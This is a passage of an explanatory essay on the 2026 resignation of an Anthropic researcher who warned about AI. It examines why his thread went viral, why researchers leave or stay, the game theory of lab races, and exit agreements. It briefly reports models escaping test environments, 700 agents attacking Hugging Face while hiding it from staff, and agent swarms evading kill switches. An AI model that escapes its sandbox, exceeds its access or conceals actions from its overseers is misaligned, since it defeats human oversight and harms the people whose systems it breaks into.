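Coxon's interviews were milder than his thread. He said on CNN that people did not need to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). Amuse on X reported that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race will have to skip steps in its oversight. He also thought the labs sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China, which helped them justify continuing.

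That seems to conflict with "Neither company is acting responsibly". The two statements are consistent if Coxon meant that building superintelligence under these conditions is irresponsible, however careful the company is. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but now believed no company could build superintelligence responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. But a reader who saw only the opening post could reasonably have concluded that he had caught the companies doing something wrong.

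On Sunday 13 September, he went further on NBC's *Meet the Press*, saying that Congress should "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves" while it works on a longer-term framework, and that the people running the labs were "completely genuine" in wanting to slow down. This is harder to reconcile with the thread, because five days earlier he had objected to private companies deciding these things, and his account of the race implied that good intentions do not survive competition. One possible explanation is that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace the day before, which he may have seen as the start of the agreement he wanted. He also argued that laws written now, such as a requirement for a "kill switch", would soon be out of date, because a swarm of AI agents might spread across the internet where no switch could reach it.

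### How many people saw it

The opening post of Coxon's thread had drawn about 171 million views by mid-September. Earlier warnings by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma drew far fewer, 6.1 million and about 1 million respectively (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By 10 September, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views in about the time Sharma's took to reach 1 million (Fortune, 2026).

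These figures count views, and X adds a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Kleine Zeitung reported 171 million readers, but nobody outside X knows how many individuals saw them. Mezha.Media cautioned in an older article about X that there are good reasons to doubt its tallies, though no better data exist. The figures also don't show how many people read on to the later posts, where Coxon made most of his argument.

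Most of the views came quickly, about two thirds of them within roughly a day if Axios' figure of 115 million is right. Other first-day figures range from the 70 million that Twin Cities PBS broadcast on Wednesday to Amuse on X's 123 million, probably because people checked at different hours. Growth then slowed, with the count at 169 million on Sunday morning and a little over 170 million after that. Benton, Engels and the chief executives all spoke too late to have caused the surge, but they helped keep the subject in the news.

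### Why this warning and not the others

Coxon's warning differed from Leike's and Sharma's, although Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and paddo wrote that all three had given the same warning. Leike complained that one company was neglecting safety, and Sharma wrote a general letter about a world in crisis. Coxon told readers that the people building AI expected it might kill them, and he gave a date. Steven Adler's January 2025 post is the closest in argument, but it was about "a very risky gamble" rather than his colleagues' private fears. Wording probably accounts for some of the difference. Kleine Zeitung reported that Coxon told CNN he had revised the thread several times with a friend and had hoped it would go "a bit viral".

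Circumstances had also changed. The table compares three resignations with the July 2026 staff letter. Its last three columns cover the usual explanations for how widely Coxon's warning spread.

| Statement | Views | Had labs disclosed break-ins by their own models? | Did most Americans oppose local data centres? | Did senior staff still at the labs back it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | None reported |
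| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | No | Opinion was turning | None reported |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | No comparable count | Yes | Yes | Yes, they signed it |
| Coxon, September 2026 | About 171 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The hacking incidents** made the danger easier to picture. When people warned in 2024 that AI might escape human control, it had never happened. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had got out of test environments and into real computers. New reports on the Hugging Face attack had come out only weeks before, and Mint wrote that they described 700 agents coordinating the attack and trying to hide it from OpenAI's staff. The news on the day Coxon resigned also made the danger easier to picture. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* noted that OpenAI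 announced that day that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for almost a century.

This probably mattered a good deal, but it cannot be enough by itself. The staff letter had more than a thousand names on it and came out a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, when the news was fresher. The press covered it, but it drew a much weaker political response.

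Lichtenberg attributes the warning's spread mainly to hostility to data centres. According to three polling and tracking groups, American opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. A later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and that 77% worried about electricity prices. Gallup found that at least 71% opposed a local data centre, a higher share than for nuclear plants. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

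People who are angry at AI companies over their electricity bills may well be quicker to share a post accusing those companies of gambling with lives. But the link is indirect, since high bills are no reason to expect extinction, and nobody surveyed the people who shared the thread about why they did. The change in opposition also looks too small to explain the spread, since it at most roughly doubled between early 2026 and September, while Coxon's warning drew more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's. A small change in mood could still push a post past some threshold, but then the threshold would explain most of the difference in views.

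According to paddo, the warning spread because serving Anthropic staff endorsed it. He argued that earlier critics had met silence from their old employers, while this time "the building answered, and it agreed". Newport's reaction in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026) fits this explanation. A computer scientist who remembered earlier warnings from former lab employees, he found the replies from people still at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation.

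Fewer people endorsed Coxon's warning than paddo counted. His list included Benton, who had already left Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution" in a blog post on the Sunday before Coxon resigned. Without them, the list is Hubinger, Marks and the two OpenAI employees. Still, Hubinger's reply gave journalists a number they could attribute to a serving executive, and by Wednesday Axios was leading its story with three Anthropic researchers rather than one.

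Hubinger wrote 83 minutes after Coxon, and nobody has published a count of the views up to that point. If the post was already spreading fast, his reply may have been a result of its success as well as a cause. The staff letter also complicates this explanation, because far more senior people signed it. However, the letter did not mention extinction, and signing a cautious request to the government is much less startling than a manager writing that his employer's products might kill everyone. Of the three explanations, this one fits the earlier cases best, though the comparison rests on only four events.

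Chance also matters more than journalists usually acknowledge. Views vary widely even when the author and audience stay the same. When Elon Musk had nearly 129 million followers, his posts often received 10 million or more views, but one about bottle feeding received 118.4 million, Mezha.Media reported. In January 2025 a photograph of a Post-it note asking a woman out at a hackathon drew over 61 million views, according to Daily Dot's *The ‘only girl at a Hackathon’ gets asked out*. The note mattered to very few people outside the room, yet the photograph got ten times as many views as Leike's total.

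Coxon briefed the Wall Street Journal beforehand and asked about ten people to share the thread. Kokotajlo, who had about 50,000 followers, shared it within ten minutes. Early promotion like this might help a post start spreading, but it is very small compared with 171 million views. X's software then determined who saw the post, and outsiders cannot inspect how. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian academics who studied the platform in 2024, found that X had restricted researchers' access to data since Musk took over.

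### How a cascade works

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an *availability cascade* helps explain how a post can keep spreading once it has started. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a claim seems more plausible when it is repeated often. Someone who hears the claim finds it easier to recall, thinks it more likely and passes it on, which makes it easier for others to recall. Newspapers then report that everyone is discussing it, which sets off another round, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

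In an *information cascade*, people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and people vote on it in turn. Each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and can see the earlier votes but not the hints behind them.

The first person's hint points to "true", so they vote "true". The second person's hint also points to "true", so they vote the same way. The third person's hint points to "false". Each earlier vote doubles the odds that the rumour is true, and the third person's own hint halves them, which leaves odds of two to one in favour. The third person therefore votes "true" against their own hint, and everyone after them is in the same position and does the same. A thousand people can agree even though only the first two votes carried any information.

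The crowd can easily be wrong. If the rumour is false, the chance that the first two hints both mislead is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. When the two votes differ, they cancel out and the next pair starts over. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a thousand people voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would almost never be wrong.

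Real users of X do not behave this neatly, and viewing a post does not mean agreeing with it. By paddo's count on 13 September, the post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Most of the audience did nothing to show whether they believed it.

There is better evidence that people started paying attention. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual traffic, a record for the page. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies that Wednesday than he normally sells in a week. A pastor in Miami took questions about AI at a Bible study. But an executive coach who spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday found that none of them took the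 threat to humanity seriously.

The replies from lab staff were a different kind of cascade. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief quiet start saying it once others do, because each person who speaks makes it a little safer for the next. This fits Hubinger, who had worked on the problem for years and did not need a viral post to persuade him. It also fits Coxon's description of executives who sound sensible in the press and are frightened in private. Because people in a preference cascade are reporting views they already held, the number who speak is evidence of what staff believe, but only indirect evidence of the danger.

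The post's 171 million views are not evidence for Coxon's claim that AI is about to become uncontrollable. They would be only if the post were more likely to get that many views if the claim were true than if it were false. X's software responds to how people react to a post, and people can react just as strongly to a false one. Amnesty International (2025) found that after the 2024 Southport attack in England, inflammatory posts went viral on X even when they were entirely false. Hinton's 2023 warning reached fewer people, but that did not make it less credible. As Lichtenberg pointed out, Kuran and Sunstein's theory also applies to true warnings, so the size of the audience is no reason to disbelieve Coxon either.

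## Why do some researchers leave and speak while others stay?

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and Evan Hubinger stayed, though both said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Belief in the danger therefore can't by itself explain who leaves. Researchers who share this worry also disagree about how much an employee can still do about it from inside a lab.

### Exit, voice and protest

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. They learn what is wrong through voice, though it takes more effort and they can ignore it.

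Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, tend to leave first. He gave the example of Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries. Loyalty keeps such people longer and gives their complaints time to work, especially if managers believe they might still leave.

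A researcher who quits an AI lab still lives in the world that its models affect, whereas a railway customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains. Hirschman argued that nobody can fully exit from a harm that falls on everyone, so the real choice is whether to speak from inside or outside. He also described a trap for those who stay. Someone who believes things would be worse without them feels more obliged to stay as things get worse, and so may never leave. He had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts.

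*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, found that fewer than one in ten of the senior American officials it counted as resigning between 1900 and 1970 protested publicly. British ministers were more willing to do so, which the book attributes largely to what happens after they resign. A minister normally keeps a seat in Parliament, can explain the decision there and may return to office, whereas an American official loses a public platform along with the job.

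AI researchers are closer to the British ministers, because their skills are scarce and organisations such as METR will hire them to do similar work. This may be one reason public protest has become fairly common among people who leave the labs over safety. Weisband and Franck's figure is also a reason not to read much into a quiet departure, since officials who disagreed strongly with a policy often left with a polite letter.

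### What leaving achieves for the person who leaves

Coxon left mainly because he felt complicit, even in the safety work he had considered doing at Anthropic. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said in an interview in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar predicament in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, someone without scruples will take it and do the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, in addition to our responsibility for how things turn out.

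A safety researcher has a better defence than George does, since the job is meant to make the technology less dangerous. But safety work can also help a lab sell its models and reassure its critics, so it's hard to do the work without helping the lab compete. Williams's argument explains why "someone else will do it anyway" failed to persuade Coxon, though it doesn't settle whether he was right to leave.

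Other people left because of what they could do outside. William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself, as Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* recalled. Someone who believes that has good reason to talk to legislators, which is easier as a former employee. In 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

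Benton described the dilemma his former colleagues at Anthropic feel. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. He chose METR to show that independent checks on the labs are possible. People who would never trust a company's report on itself may believe an outside evaluator.

Independent researchers usually see less than employees do. Anthropic has given METR's researchers unusual access, letting them review internal data and interview staff. But Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Benton may be more believable at METR than he was at Anthropic, but he may also know less about what happens inside Anthropic.

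### The case for staying

Many people who fear superintelligence work on it because they think the result would be worse without them. Alberto, in The Algorithmic Bridge, described them as people who "would rather be doing anything else". They have a serious argument. If Anthropic's most worried researchers left, the company would keep training models, and the people deciding how to test them would be less worried on average. Nobody has shown that the researchers' work is useless, and few people can do it.

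Scarcity also gives staff bargaining power that they lose when they leave. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a company can replace most striking workers, but a dozen top AI researchers who threaten to walk out will probably get a meeting whatever the law requires. American labour law would protect them too, since a company may not fire two or more employees for acting together over working conditions, which the law calls "concerted activity". Working conditions could include whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams, and the automation of AI research, which would take the researchers' own jobs.

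The same article suggests that staff at rival labs could make deals that their employers can't. If OpenAI ordered its researchers to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse the same work. Agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. But American labour law doesn't protect supervisors, and many of the best-known worried researchers lead teams.

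People who stay have had some success. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to report one case. Hubinger's public reply to Coxon is another example of what staying makes possible.

Hirschman's worry that departures leave fewer people to object from within also applies here. By Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left within months in 2024. Staying carries a different risk. Hirschman noticed in the Vietnam case that a government can get used to its resident dissenter, hear him out at every meeting and then do what it had already planned, and a lab can treat its safety team the same way.

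Coxon's exit in September 2026 seems to have emboldened staff who stayed. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Another said Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Six people at the AI companies said staff were now urging top executives to pause development. Two days after Coxon's thread, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

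Hirschman came to think that exit and voice could reinforce each other. In 1993 he wrote that the mass departures from East Germany in 1989 had encouraged those who stayed to protest. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, likewise wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. He argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this works because companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. On this view, the people who resign make the objectors' threat believable, and a lab needs some of each.

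### What one departure does to a lab's speed

The direct effect of one resignation on the race is tiny. Anthropic reported about 5,300 staff in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. If the company's speed were proportional to its headcount, losing an average employee for a year would set it back about an hour and forty minutes, and losing someone as productive as fifty average employees would set it back about three and a half days.

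Even this probably overstates the effect, because a company replaces people who leave. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and has since added roughly six a day. AI also does more of the work now. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. The rule of thumb could understate the effect for the few people who know something nobody else at the lab knows.

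A mass departure would slow a lab more. If all 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July staff letter on its first day left for a year, the company would lose about a tenth of its staff and, by the same arithmetic, be delayed by about five weeks. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a similar delay, of at least six weeks, to the company's next pretraining run. He could order that alone, which is a point in favour of persuading executives.

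Leaving can also weaken a lab's safety work more than it slows the lab down. A researcher who quits a safety team of thirty shrinks it by more than 3% and has almost no effect on how fast the company trains models. If Coxon's exit slowed the race at all, it must have done so by changing what other people believed or did.

### The argument over staying ahead

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the race much as worried researchers defend staying at their labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. A careful company can therefore reduce the total risk if others copy it, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they come under pressure to match practices that attract good staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei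 asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei's own argument gives some support to public resignations. If recruits can influence a lab by explaining why they didn't join, employees can influence one by explaining why they left.

Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to pull others up, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had argued that the alternatives were worse, because not building the technology at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast would be reckless.

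Shaya Zarkesh once believed this. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers, and left at about the same time as Benton. He did not speak publicly until three months later, after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

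He attributes the problem to his former colleagues' altruism, not to cynicism. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, he argues, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and weakening a safety policy to do so becomes easier to justify. He gives Anthropic's history as an example. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. He adds that it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

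The belief also depends on the rivals being untrustworthy. If Anthropic's staff thought better of OpenAI, they would have less reason to race against it, so they have an incentive to keep thinking badly of it. Zarkesh found the same incentive in himself. He had been proud of his work, and it deeply unsettled him to consider that it might have made the world worse. He now thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese labs better models to learn from. He also thinks its hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation.

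Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied in public. The nearest thing to an answer is Amodei's November essay, which came out the day before the letter. Amodei could say that Anthropic is already doing what Zarkesh wants, since its delay does not depend on what rivals do and it has let in outside evaluators. Zarkesh gives it "a great deal of credit" for both. But OpenAI had just made a safety-related disclosure, and the essay covered it in one sentence, which Zarkesh found dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report of the dispute.

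People with an incentive to distrust OpenAI may still be right to distrust it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several people who left OpenAI complained that it had not kept its word. Zarkesh's change of mind may also be biased, because someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a reason to conclude that leaving was right.

Mowshowitz objects that, whatever anyone's motives, Anthropic joins the race to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and so draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a mistake because the safety standard at "the top" is still too low. He also argues that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would have less force. But Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprinted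 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### A game with two labs

Zarkesh and Amodei partly disagree about whether labs would act differently if they trusted each other. A small example from game theory shows when they would. Two labs, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. The table gives A's payoffs, using invented numbers, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | If B paces | If B races |
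|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing if B paces (4 rather than 3) and also if B races (1 rather than 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they'd get from pacing together. A promise by B to pace doesn't change A's choice, even if A believes it, because A gets its highest payoff by racing while B paces.

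The assurance game differs only in that racing alone is now worth 2, so A wants to pace if B will pace and to race if B will race. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is more than one half. If A's estimate is 40%, racing is worth 1.4 and pacing 1.2. At 60%, racing is worth 1.6 and pacing 1.8. A credible statement that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would therefore lead A to pace instead of race, even though no payoff had changed.

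Distrust can sustain itself this way. If A's staff put *p* at 40%, A races. B sees A racing, lowers its own estimate and races too, and A's staff conclude that they were right about B. This cycle also explains why John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, signed the July letter. In a comment on the website of *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. To coordinate, each lab has to know that the others are worried, and that the others know it too.

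The danger of racing can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other game. Suppose a lab that races alone has some chance of losing control of its system and ending up with nothing. If that chance is above 25%, the lab's average payoff falls from 4 to below 3. At Hubinger's figure of 10%, the average would be 3.6 and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The 25% cut-off depends on the invented payoffs, but a warning could matter by convincing executives that racing is more dangerous than they thought, or by convincing each lab that the other would like to stop.

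Real labs sometimes behave as though they were in an assurance game. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside rivals. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, Altman wrote that "we will do the same", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reported. These statements are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also make them to get its rival to slow down, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 4.

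Sacrifices are better evidence than statements that a lab wants to slow down, provided its rivals can see them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the delayed training run or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors of a delay of more than a month in an October filing. The filing makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in such filings carry legal risk, but it also makes the delay look less like a new concession. Former employees could help convince rivals. Coxon has criticised the labs as sharply as anyone, so rivals have more reason to listen to him than to the labs' press offices when he says their leaders are "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down.

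A legal penalty for racing can work even if the labs don't trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2 for racing would cut A's payoffs from racing to 2 and −1, so pacing would be better for A whatever B did. Current law may instead discourage pacing. Two people with knowledge of the matter told reporters that the labs share Benton's worry about antitrust law.

### Racing to the Precipice

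Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model of the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The chance that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution, so a winning team with a precaution level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

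A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a number called enmity if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. At full enmity, the follower will drop every precaution if that gives it any chance of winning, so the leader can't raise its own precautions above 0.3 without risking defeat, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.6, because losing to it is then worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the follower. To win, the follower would have to cut its own precautions below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. The risk of disaster falls to 40%, with the same technology and the same lead. In general, the leader can set its precautions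 as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This supports Zarkesh's argument, since less hostility makes the leader safer. It also partly supports Amodei's, because doubling the lead to 0.6 at full enmity reduces the risk by just as much. A resignation that slowed only the leader would slightly increase the risk, while one that slowed the follower would reduce it. But the model doesn't include a lab that is careful by character, as Amodei says Anthropic is, or allow a leader to speed up everyone else, as Zarkesh says Anthropic did.

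"Racing to the Precipice" found that danger can rise with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another. A team has more to gain from cutting precautions when it knows it is just behind, because it can see that a small cut would put it ahead.

That complicates an OpenAI disclosure that impressed Zarkesh. The company published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded numbers at any lab. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would reciprocate. He accepted that the measure is only a rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits the company. The teams in the 2013 model can't make agreements, but real labs can, and they would need figures like these to check that everyone is complying. Until they reach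 an agreement, rivals can also use the figures to see how far behind they are.

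## What are departing researchers free to say?

Researchers at AI labs sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still applies after they leave. It typically covers model designs, training methods, unreleased test results and a lot of internal discussion. Former employees who post such material risk a lawsuit under the agreement and trade-secret law, although the lab itself can publish its own secrets, as OpenAI did with its perplexity losses.

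Confidentiality agreements leave people free to give opinions and discuss anything already public. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the employer, prohibits criticism even when it is true or based on public facts. Companies usually get people to sign by offering money, or by threatening to take away money they already have. Much of a lab employee's pay is equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value, which vests in stages over several years. People who leave normally keep their vested equity and lose the rest, as Coxon did.

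Suppose a researcher believes her lab cut a safety test short because a rival was about to release a model. If she owes the company only confidentiality, she can write that competition is eroding safety, but she can't safely name the test, the model or the date. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't criticise the lab at all, though she might still be able to say that the whole industry is moving too fast. Both contracts push her towards a general warning that nobody can check, which is partly why so many resignation statements lack specifics.

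Some departing researchers have worked around limits on disclosing inside information by relying on public documents. Alex Turner built his case against Google largely from its published pledges, and Zoë Hitzig built hers against OpenAI from its published advertising rules. Jan Leike took more of a risk when he wrote that his team at OpenAI had struggled for computing power, since that was internal information.

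### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, the week Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that its exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from disclosing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was most of what they had earned there.

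Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he quit that April, saying he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published leaked papers that cast doubt on his account. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents, dated April 2023, that gave the company power over former employees' vested equity. The papers also let OpenAI exclude former staff from the organised sales where they could sell their equity. The company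 had given some people only seven days to decide whether to sign.

Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely, so Altman may have been telling the truth. But the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it. A departing employee with seven days to decide and a few million dollars at stake was unlikely to test whether the company would enforce it.

OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of the first article. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released them from existing promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity, which Sayidali and colleagues credit to the press coverage because the law gave him little protection.

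In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal authorities.

The agreements also make silence harder to interpret, because some people who left OpenAI quietly before the reversal may have signed a promise they could not mention.

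### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had a similar practice, though people who refused had less money at stake. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and not to reveal the promise. Anthropic had put these terms in severance agreements, which give people extra money when they leave.

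Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had since recognised that this "conflicts with our mission" and had begun removing them that June. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

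McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called the claim that they were unclear a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, said that his own agreement was very explicit about this and that Anthropic had released him from it.

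McCandlish's point about equity is important because someone who turns down severance pay gives up a bonus, whereas someone who refused OpenAI's terms risked money they had already earned. The critics have the better case on secrecy, since Nanda was describing a contract he had signed himself. Anthropic's clean-up also began only after the scandal at OpenAI, which counts against the company.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. A company can withdraw such a promise by rewriting the policy, and Anthropic has since overhauled that policy.

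### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were Nanda and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and William Saunders were among those who used their names.

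The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They said ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

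The letter asked the companies to adopt four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It should run an anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
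4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first.

The first principle would have ended the agreements described above, and OpenAI had already mostly complied with it. The fourth principle is the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide that the official channels had failed and then publish company secrets. A lab has reason to worry that an employee could misjudge the danger or publish something useful to a rival. The signatories answered that a company could avoid the problem by building a process its staff trusted.

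The principles were voluntary, and OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. Making the principles binding would require legislation.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from retaliation. They differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and where they may report it. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Does it protect a public post? |
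|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the most serious AI risks | Specific and substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody broke a law | Not explicitly |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law | Yes, under certain conditions |
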